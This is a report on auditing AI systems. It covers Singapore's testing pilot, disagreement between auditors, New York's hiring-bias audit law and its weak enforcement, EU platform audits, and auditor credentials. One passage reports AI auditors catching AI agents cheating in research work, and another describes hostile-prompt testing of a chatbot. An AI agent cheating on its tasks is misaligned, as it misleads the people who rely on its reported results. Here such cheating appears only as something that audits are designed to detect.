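Experiments use models that researchers have deliberately given flaws, whereas the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Singapore launched in February 2025, had outside firms test real applications. The AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to Singapore's media and technology regulator, brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that used generative AI. The applications included a bank's email writer, an airport chatbot and a tool for screening job candidates. The testers had to examine the whole application, not just the underlying model.

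Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, though two used tens of thousands or more. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. A set of 300 random cases would usually miss a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. But many testers aimed their cases at particular risks, which can reveal a fault much sooner.

Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported for 13 of the 17 applications. Standard benchmarks were of little use for checking whether a chatbot answered correctly from a company's own documents, so testers often had to write or generate new cases. The organisations also decided which risks to prioritise, and most chose inaccuracy, non-compliance with rules for their particular use, and unsafe content.

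In the pilot, one tester had access to an application's internal steps. Changi General Hospital uses AI to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up care. The tester, Softserve, checked the final recommendation, compared the facts the AI had extracted with an expert's version, and worked out what the medical guideline recommended for those facts. If the application recommended the wrong follow-up after a colonoscopy, Softserve could use this method to tell whether it had miscounted the polyps or misapplied the guideline.

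The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot cannot show how many faults the testers found or missed. It does show that outside testing of working applications is practical, and it shows where that testing gets difficult. Singapore followed it with a testing programme that opened in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*.

### Would two auditors reach the same conclusion?

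Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the conclusions of separate audit organisations that examined the same AI system against the same criteria. Without such a study, a buyer cannot tell how far a clean report depends on the choice of auditor.

The Singapore pilot had two firms test Changi Airport's chatbot, which came close to a check on whether auditors agree. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce harmful content. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 ordinary conversations on each topic, looking mainly for invented answers and needless refusals. The firms were mostly looking for different faults, and the case study does not publish their results, so it cannot show whether they would have agreed.

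The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* comes closest to a direct comparison. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same tests to the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of school mathematics problems, their scores at first differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two.

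On a reading test, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the American institute's evaluation, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. If an audit criterion had required a score of 80, the model would have passed only in the United States. The experts who ran these evaluations were cooperating, used public tests and met every week. Results could easily differ more between competing audit firms that choose their own tests and keep them secret.

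AI auditors have made such comparisons easier, with mixed results. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three AI models from different companies received the same instructions and checked the same 300 scientific solutions for invalid shortcuts to the right answer. Two of them each flagged about 26% of the solutions, while the third flagged 46.4%. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI auditors from three companies agreed completely on 40 records of AI agents' research work, flagging none of them. They also caught all five known cases of cheating, but the researchers had based the auditors' instructions on the kinds of cheating in those cases. The agreement is good evidence for precise criteria, but it does not show that the auditors would notice a new kind of cheating.

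Comparisons between human and AI auditors can also mislead. In the network's exercise on AI agents, human annotators could see the AI judges' verdicts when they made their own. The human judgements were therefore not independent, and their agreement with the AI verdicts could make the AI judges look more accurate than they were.

Auditors who agree can also share a mistake. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compared human experts with AI auditors at checking test questions for errors. One question asked about "all" the genes meeting a certain condition, but the official solution left out two samples, and this was not disclosed. All five AI models detected the omission, but the experts missed it. In another case, an expert added an instruction about number formats that the question probably did not need.

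## What happened when the law required audits

Many companies will not order an audit of their AI unless a law makes them. New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. New York's law sets no pass mark or qualifications for auditors, and it lets employers judge whether it applies to them. Few employers have published an audit, and many of the published ones reveal little about whether the tool is biased. The European rules require much more of auditors and platforms, though some of their criteria are just as open to interpretation.

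### What New York's law requires

Suppose the retailer has shops in New York and uses its applicant-screening tool to fill jobs there. Every year it must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The central calculation compares the rates at which the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.28. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get the group's "impact ratio", which here is 1 for men and 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70 for women. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law does not require figures for age or disability.

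American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination that deserves a closer look. The retailer's tool, at 0.70, would fall below that threshold, but Local Law 144 does not set this or any other threshold. The retailer could publish the 0.70 ratio, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144, though it might face a claim under other discrimination law.

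The ratio can also mislead because it ignores the number of applicants. With 100 men and 100 women, a tool that treated the sexes alike would still produce a gap of 12 percentage points or more about 7% of the time. With 1,000 of each, it would almost never do so, yet the ratio would be 0.70 in both cases.

If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. But if the retailer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a ninth of a man's. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism, that the required figures may not reflect the cut-off scores employers choose.

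The law defines an independent auditor mainly as someone with no financial stake in the tool or the employer. It does not require a licence, an examination or experience with hiring software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may leave out data from particular periods, as long as the report discloses this.

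### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for the required documents as a job applicant might. In the autumn of 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit report. Most of the employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or restaurants.

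About 95% of these employers posted nothing, and nobody outside the companies can tell which of them broke the law and which the law does not cover. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." An employer may have posted nothing because it has no such tool, because it has decided that its tool is exempt, or because it is hiding a bad result.

Employers have a lot of discretion to decide that they are exempt. The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A retailer that ranks applicants mainly by a screening tool's score therefore needs an audit, while a retailer that uses the same tool but says its managers give the score and the application letter equal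 weight does not. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The published results may also be better than the unpublished ones. The reports in this study contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This can be rational, because an employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. The penalty for violating Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, and the employer may never have to pay it.

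The law may still have changed some behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers were avoiding the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. This would have helped applicants only if the people who replaced the tools were less biased, and the law requires no figures on human recruiters.

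### Auditors who disagreed about what an auditor is

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), drew on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees offered four services, sometimes in combination: preparing companies for an audit, carrying out the audit, advising on how to reduce bias, and certifying that another auditor had done the work properly.

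The New York auditors disagreed about which of these services an independent auditor could sell. Some saw no conflict in auditing a tool and advising the same client on how to improve it. Others thought an auditor should never give advice, and two of them refused to call themselves auditors for that reason. Some employers had used their own staff, reasoning that another department counted as independent. Accountants and ISO certification bodies have rules for most of these questions, but these auditors had to decide for themselves or borrow standards from other fields.

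Getting the data was often harder than analysing it. The law places duties on the employer, but the vendor that sold the tool usually holds the data and may refuse to share it for fear of revealing trade secrets. Confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also made the data harder to get. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the necessary records.

Some of the data on race and sex that the audits needed did not exist. The city's rules forbid auditors from guessing an applicant's race or sex, but interviewees said that people often inferred both from names. One client had no records of sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are. An impact ratio calculated from that assumption would not measure how the tool treated women.

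The rules also gave little guidance on choosing a sample. One auditor said in an interview that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor added that they would never do this, but a reader of the published table could not check.

Groves and colleagues did hear of some benefits. One auditor's clients got a single document describing their AI system, and their staff began to discuss responsible AI. Another interviewee compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones possible. Still, most of the auditors did not think the law worked particularly well.

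### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every bias audit they could find. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, published by 31 organisations. Eleven firms had conducted the audits. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group produced the most reports, about a fifth each, followed by BABL AI.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386 than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios and needed only one low ratio to be included in the 53%. The result also shows that some employers publish unflattering numbers.

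Auditors even calculated impact ratios differently. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1. In most of these cases, the auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, an auditor might decide not to use a very small group as the comparison even though it had the highest rate. So requiring a specific formula was not enough to make the results comparable.

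A bigger problem was missing information about applicants. In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the people the tool had assessed. Suppose the retailer's tool also assessed 20 women who did not state their sex, in addition to the 100 men and 100 women who did. If the tool rejected all 20, the women's selection rate would be 28 of 120 and their impact ratio 0.58. If it selected them all, the rate would be 48 of 120 and the ratio 1. The published ratio would be 0.70 in both cases, although the first is a serious disparity and the second is no disparity.

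Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unrealistic because it assumes that all the missing people belong to whichever group is being examined. When the researchers assumed that the missing people were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

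The law allows audits to use "test data" instead of real applicants' data when an employer has too few records for a statistically meaningful result, and 16% of the reports relied on test data. In at least one of them, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so an audit like this will usually find little bias however the real tool behaves.

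Other audits used real data, but from other employers. Auditors may pool records from several companies that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own records. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appeared to share some results from the same underlying analysis. If the retailer set a much higher cut-off score than the companies in the pool, its applicants would learn very little from the pooled figures.

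Despite these gaps, some companies described their results in sweeping terms. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were free from the influence of "any biases", but the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which that auditor failed a tool.

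### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. The state Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The small number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were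 obeying the law.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The department had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the review could not have caught an employer that posted nothing.

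Accounts differ on how much the law limited the department. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department could act on its own initiative but rarely did.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and would gain from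 stricter enforcement. However, DLA Piper's account of the Comptroller's findings agrees with theirs.

The department gained a new head and more resources in 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the American law firm WilmerHale, reports that Commissioner Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, has made algorithmic decision-making one of the department's early priorities. The mayor has increased the department's budget and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) said the city was working on a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers.

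It is not yet clear how much of this new capacity will go to Local Law 144. Analysts who can request a vendor's records could find employers that should have posted an audit, but they could not make an employer stop using a tool with a ratio of 0.70 unless the city changed the law.

### What Europe requires of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A DSA audit is partly an AI audit because it covers recommender systems, the software that decides which posts, videos or products each user sees. It also covers much more than AI, including how platforms handle illegal content and advertising.

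Under Article 37, a platform must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* explains that the auditor must reach a conclusion with a "reasonable level of assurance", the stronger of the two levels that accountants use. The report must name the auditor, summarise the main findings and give an opinion on whether the platform complied, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), any opinion other than "positive" must come with specific recommendations and a recommended timetable. By contrast, a bias audit in New York can consist of a table of ratios with no opinion.

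The Commission has supplemented the Act with detailed rules on method. *Addressing the regulatory gap* describes a draft of these rules under which auditors would consider three kinds of risk. Inherent risk is the chance that a breach arises, control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it. Accountants often treat these as probabilities and multiply them. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a recommender system breaches some duty and a 40% chance that the platform's checks would miss it. To keep the overall risk of an undetected breach at 5%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 25%, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the platform has no useful checks, the auditor can accept a detection risk of only 10% and has to test more.

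This is a sensible way to plan an audit, and New York's rules contain nothing like it. But the auditor has to estimate the detection risk, and the experiments with planted faults suggest these estimates can be badly wrong for AI systems.

Article 37 also says who may do the audit. The organisation must have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics. It must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to for 12 months after. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. But the Act doesn't name a qualification that would prove technical competence, and the platform still chooses the auditor.

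Large accounting firms did much of the first round of DSA audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of four reports from that round, lists EY as the auditor of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG as the auditor of TikTok. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) cites other reports from the round on YouTube, Snapchat, Pinterest and several Google services, with EY again among the auditors. In New York, by contrast, Groves and colleagues found that the consulting firms offering DSA audits were not doing bias audits under Local Law 144. The DSA's stricter rules on expertise and assurance may favour large firms with established procedures, but the size of the clients and of their fees may also favour them.

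Whether these firms can audit a recommender system depends on what they test. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user, one of the duties *Beyond the Checkbox* examines. An auditor could open the settings page and confirm that the option exists. That would count as evidence, but it would not show whether the option works. To test that, the auditor could set up two groups of accounts, have one watch only football and the other only cooking, and then switch profiling off for both. If the football accounts still get football, the platform is probably still profiling them.

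Other duties are much vaguer. Platforms must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to public debate or to children's well-being, and take reasonable and effective measures against them. Competent auditors could disagree about whether a platform's measures were reasonable, just as they could disagree about whether a hiring tool is fair.

### Bad audits and weak enforcement

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
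|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A required calculation with no pass mark | The Act's duties, some precise and some vague |
| Auditor | No financial stake in the tool or the employer | Independence rules, plus proven expertise and technical competence |
| Result | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | A positive, qualified or negative opinion |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's own website | The report, without confidential parts |
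| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The penalties differ greatly. A platform with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, but a negative audit opinion doesn't lead to a fine automatically, because the Commission must first establish a breach itself. After a negative opinion, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. New York employers don't have to respond to a bad result.

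Neither law guarantees a complete public record. New York has no central register, and Gerchick and colleagues saw employers erase the record of an old audit by posting a new one at the same web address. Platforms must publish their DSA reports but may remove confidential material, so readers may not see the evidence behind an opinion. Pinterest's first report, for example, was published with redactions.

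If New York's law were perfectly enforced, every complaint would reach the right office, and every employer covered by the law would post an audit on time. Applicants would know far more about which companies use these tools, and auditors could no longer rely on nobody checking their work. But many reports would still lack the race or sex of large numbers of applicants, because the law allows such gaps as long as the report discloses them. Employers could still avoid the law by giving a tool's score slightly less weight, and the retailer could still comply while rejecting women at a much higher rate than men.

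Perfect audits would do little better under New York's actual enforcement. An auditor could examine the retailer's tool thoroughly, find a ratio of 0.70 and trace it to a question about gaps in employment. The retailer could then post nothing, and the city would be unlikely to notice.

Some failures involve both the auditor and the officials who review the audit, so a law that requires competent auditors also needs officials who can recognise bad audits. An audit that uses random numbers as applicants' scores is bad, but an official who understood the method could have rejected it. The city's reviewers found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones, so the city evidently needed reviewers with more expertise or better procedures.

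## What an AI auditor must be able to do, and how credentials test it

Neither New York's hiring law nor the EU's Digital Services Act names a qualification an auditor must hold. Several organisations now sell credentials in AI auditing, mostly based on multiple-choice exams. Nobody seems to have checked whether the people who pass are better at finding faults.

### The skills an audit needs

The skills an auditor needs depend on the audit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), which covers audits of how well AI systems withstand errors and attacks, lists machine learning, software engineering, cybersecurity, statistics, law or policy, auditing, and knowledge of the field where the system is used. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors of frontier AI developers need at least deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Some tasks need more,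 such as enough biology to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

At the retailer, each skill would help with a different problem in the customer-service agent or the applicant-screening tool.

| Skill | What it could help an auditor notice |
|---|---|
| Audit method and evidence | The records show three changes of model but only one re-test |
| Machine learning and testing | The agent promises excluded refunds only in long conversations |
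| Data and statistics | An impact ratio of 0.70 comes from too few applicants to mean much |
| Software and security | The order-lookup tool never checks who is asking |
| Field of use | The agent ignores the longer returns period at Christmas |
| Law | The retailer has not told applicants that it uses a screening tool |
| Ethics and independence | The auditor helped design the system and should turn down the job |

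An exam can test whether auditors know the rules on conflicts of interest, but not whether they will follow them when a large client complains. Independence also depends on the auditor's situation. Verma and colleagues warn that people who act as both auditor and consultant may erode public trust, however competent they are.

Every auditor needs some of these skills. An auditor who does not understand sampling may accept 20 hand-picked conversations as proof that the agent works, and one who knows nothing about language models will struggle to question a specialist. But few people know machine learning, security and employment law in depth. According to a note in ISO/IEC 42006, the competencies needed to certify an AI management system are "potentially not present in one natural person".

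A team of specialists can still leave gaps. Suppose a security specialist confirms that outsiders cannot break into the retailer's order database, while a machine-learning specialist confirms that the agent describes orders accurately. Both may do good work without either testing what the agent does when given a neighbour's order number. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to coordinate the specialists, see the results of any separate security tests and take responsibility for the whole audit. They recognise that the lead could end up putting their name to an audit that a subcontractor really carried out, and they suggest that leads sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

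*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* recommends that an audit team state how lacking a necessary skill limits its conclusions. For example, a team without an employment lawyer could report the screening tool's impact ratio but should not conclude that the tool is legal.

Auditors may also need to learn how a particular company works. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits inside organisations where AI systems do part of the research. Auditors would need to be as qualified as subject experts and to study the organisation's architecture, methods and standards before they start. An outside auditor would therefore have to work with the developer for an extended period. The proposal also includes rotating auditors, because they can become too familiar with the organisation.

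### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

The certification industry's rules on AI auditors' competence, in clause 7 of ISO/IEC 42006, are the most detailed. As NABCB's checklist shows, a certification body must first define the technical area of an audit by the type of AI, its use or both. For the retailer's agent, this could be natural language processing in retail. The certification body then sets competence criteria for each role, though the team can meet some of the knowledge requirements collectively.

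| Subject | What every auditor must know | What the team must know between them |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Audit principles, ISO/IEC 42001 and how to monitor and measure a management system | Every control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 |
| AI | Basic concepts, terms and the life cycle of an AI system | Machine learning and data science, including algorithms and tools |
| Risk | – | Risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias and, where relevant, security |
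| The client | Its sector's terms, technologies, risks and practices | Software development and the industry's good practice on trustworthy AI |
| Law | – | The legal obligations that apply to AI |

This division of labour is sensible, but the certification body decides how deep the knowledge must go, so two accredited bodies could set quite different levels. Clause 7 also does not require a test of whether auditors can find faults in an AI system. The nearest requirement is that the team can trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system, which is useful but only helps once somebody has noticed the harm. With the address leak, auditors might start from a customer's complaint and work back to an impact assessment that did not cover who could look up an order.

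People who review audit reports must have the audit team's combined knowledge, including of machine learning. The officials who reviewed bias audits in New York City might have benefited from such a rule. Whoever makes the final decision can know less, as long as another employee reviewed the report. The people who plan the audit and choose the team also need only basic AI knowledge, so they may struggle to judge the specialists they choose.

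**Experience.** An auditor needs education or training equivalent to a university degree, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. The auditor must also complete 24 hours of training and have either spent at least ten days auditing management systems or taken part in three such audits. The audit experience must be recent and supervised, but it can come from audits of quality management or information security. The certification body must keep evidence of the auditor's qualifications and continuing training.

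A team leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three management-system audits and worked under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people could meet the second condition when the standard appeared, so until the end of 2027 experience of three information-security audits can substitute for the ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The exception was probably unavoidable, but it means some of today's team leaders may have learned the job entirely by auditing another subject.

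**Observation.** ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for these certification bodies, requires a competent evaluator to watch a new auditor at work. After that, the certification body monitors the auditor through further on-site observation, the auditor's reports and feedback from clients or the market. An evaluator can see whether the auditor asks good questions and follows up on weak answers. But the evaluator doesn't know every fault in the client's system, and so may not notice what the auditor missed. Client feedback is even less useful, because a client may well prefer an auditor who misses faults.

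**Technical experts.** A technical expert on the audit team works under an auditor's direction, and the client agrees to the expert's role in advance. If an expert found the missing identity check in the order-lookup tool, the auditor would decide whether it broke a requirement. Experts can supplement auditors' knowledge, but every auditor must still be able to apply knowledge of AI in the audit.

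ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes a technical expert's time from the length of the audit, while ISO/IEC 42006 describes its required audit times as covering both the audit team and any technical experts on site. If the expert's time does not count, each day with an expert is an extra cost, and a certification body that competes on price has a reason not to use one.

### Evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

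The EU has a different set of qualifications for people who test the most capable general-purpose models. These qualifications appear in the safety chapter of a code that developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. It gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

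- A PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk.
- Having developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used.
- Three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Outside evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk they are assessing and experience evaluating models. They must also protect sensitive information and not depend on the developer financially or operationally.

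A virologist with a PhD and experience of testing models could qualify under the Code without ever having checked whether a set of company records was complete. An experienced ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would know how to check the records but might be unable to elicit a model's full capabilities. The difference in requirements is reasonable, since the Code concerns evaluations and ISO/IEC 42006 concerns management-system audits. An audit of a whole developer, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would need both kinds of people.

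The Code also calls for evaluators to have adequate computing power, staff, information and access to the model. It treats at least 20 working days as suitable for most evaluations.

Under the Code, a developer can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early and fails to find qualified ones, for instance after a public call that stays open for 20 working days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The exception is understandable because there are few evaluators. But the Code does not name an exam or register to establish who is qualified, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether qualified evaluators were unavailable or the developer was too selective.

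### ISACA's exam for experienced auditors

ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit credential (AAIA) is for people who already have an audit or accounting qualification. At first, candidates needed to be certified information systems auditors, certified internal auditors or American certified public accountants. In July 2025, ISACA added six accounting designations from Canada, Australia, Japan and the international accountancy body ACCA. ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* has a longer list that includes chartered accountants from England and Wales and certified accountants from Nigeria and Hong Kong. Accountants and internal auditors on the list must also focus on IT audit or IT advisory work.

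These prerequisites provide some assurance that candidates understand audit method. The wider list admits more candidates, but the added designations are in accounting, so the exam still has to establish that candidates understand AI. Machine-learning engineers without one of these qualifications still cannot take the exam, even if the EU's Code would accept them as evaluators.

ISACA's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Exam Candidate Guide* describes a 150-minute exam of 90 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Candidates may not use notes or a calculator. The pass mark is 450 on a scale from 200 to 800. ISACA adjusts the scale to make different versions of the exam comparable, so 450 does not correspond to a fixed percentage of correct answers. Candidates who fail can retake the exam up to three times within a year, for $459 or $599 each time.

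Governance and risk make up 33% of the exam, AI operations 46%, and auditing tools and techniques 21%. None of the three has a minimum score, so strong answers on governance can make up for weak ones on operations. Testing techniques for AI are one of seven topics under operations. If those topics had equal weight, testing techniques would account for about six of the 90 questions, although the tools section also covers audit testing and sampling.

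Most of the exam is about auditing AI rather than using it in audits. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* explains that the 21% for tools and techniques covers audit techniques for AI systems as well as the use of AI in audit work, so the share for using AI is probably well below 21%. Of the 23 tasks in the outline, only two are about using AI in an audit. About half concern an organisation's policies, responsibilities and programmes, such as those for privacy or staff awareness. The exam therefore suits an audit of how the retailer manages its agent better than an audit of the agent itself.

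A multiple-choice question can test whether a candidate knows that an order-lookup tool should check the customer's identity, but an auditor at the retailer has to think of looking for that check without seeing it among four options.

After passing the exam, candidates have five years to apply for the credential. ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* requires holders to complete ten hours of AI training a year. They renew every three years through continuing education, without another exam, according to *Certification*, a page in the American occupational database O*NET OnLine. Someone who passed in 2025 could therefore remain certified for many years without showing again that they understand current systems.

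### Many kinds of lead auditor

Several companies certify people as ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors, and their requirements vary. PECB uses one exam for three grades of ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, which differ in the experience they require. According to the training company Digicomp's course page, *PECB Certified ISO/IEC 42001 Auditor*, the exam has 80 multiple-choice questions, lasts three hours and has a pass mark of 70%. It is open-book, so it depends less on memory than ISACA's exam does.

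| Role or credential | Work experience | Audit experience |
|---|---|---|
| PECB provisional auditor | None | None |
| PECB auditor | Two years, one of them in AI | 200 hours |
| PECB lead auditor | Five years, two of them in AI | 300 hours |
| Auditor under ISO/IEC 42006 | Four years in IT or data protection, and one related to AI | Ten days or three management-system audits |

PECB's requirements for its two higher grades compare well with the ISO minimum. 200 hours is 25 eight-hour days, and PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* requires the 300 hours to come from audits of AI management systems. However, PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Provisional Auditor* says that even the lowest grade proves that the holder "has gained the necessary expertise to audit" such systems. That is a lot to claim for someone who has passed an open-book exam and never audited anything, so employers should note that the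 grade is only provisional.

Other providers offer credentials with the same title but different exams. TRECCERT's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* requires a score of 60%, among other requirements. GSDC's *Certified ISO 42001 Lead Auditor* requires 26 marks out of 40, or 65%, and includes a free second attempt. Pass marks alone do not show which credential is hardest to earn, because scoring 60% on a difficult exam may take more skill than scoring 70% on an easy one.

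BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Practitioner* (2024) sets out a path from practitioner to professional to certified professional. The path includes a course on AI concepts, several exams and a part called "Practical Application". That part could test skills that multiple-choice questions miss if candidates have to audit a realistic case.

ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation that writes audit criteria for AI, ties its credentials to particular sets of criteria. For example, an auditor can qualify to audit under New York's hiring law by studying ForHumanity's criteria for it and passing an exam. All of its certified auditors must take ForHumanity's *Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS)*, commit to continuing education and follow a code of ethics. A client learns more from such a specific credential than from a general title. But ForHumanity both writes the criteria and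 examines the auditors, so an auditor who knows the criteria thoroughly could still miss problems they leave out.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' certificate in using AI for audit work is weak evidence that someone can audit an AI system. The institute's course on assessing AI projects is more relevant.

PECB names four bodies, from the United States, Britain, South Korea and France, that have accredited it to certify people under ISO/IEC 17024. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* also describes the company's lead auditor scheme as complying with ISO/IEC 17024. A scheme can comply with a standard without being accredited, so an employer should check whether PECB's accreditation covers its ISO/IEC 42001 credentials. ISACA's 2025 candidate guide lists four other ISACA credentials as accredited, but not AAIA. PECB's pages and ISACA's guide refer to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024,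 not the current one.

Accreditation gives candidates some protection against a careless or unfair certifier. In ISACA's guide, accreditation means that procedures meet requirements for "openness, balance, consensus, and due process". An exam can meet these requirements and still be poor at identifying people who can find an address leak.

### A foundation tier and specialist endorsements

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors. Everyone accredited would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then earn endorsements in specialities such as capability evaluation, alignment, control, information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity. (Here, alignment concerns whether a model's aims match its developer's intentions, and control concerns keeping it in check if they don't.)

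The programme would also accredit organisations, based on their credentialed staff and their quality management. Governments could require that some contracts go to accredited organisations. People without accreditation could still do limited work on an audit, such as technical analysis, so a biologist could test a model without first learning to plan a whole audit.

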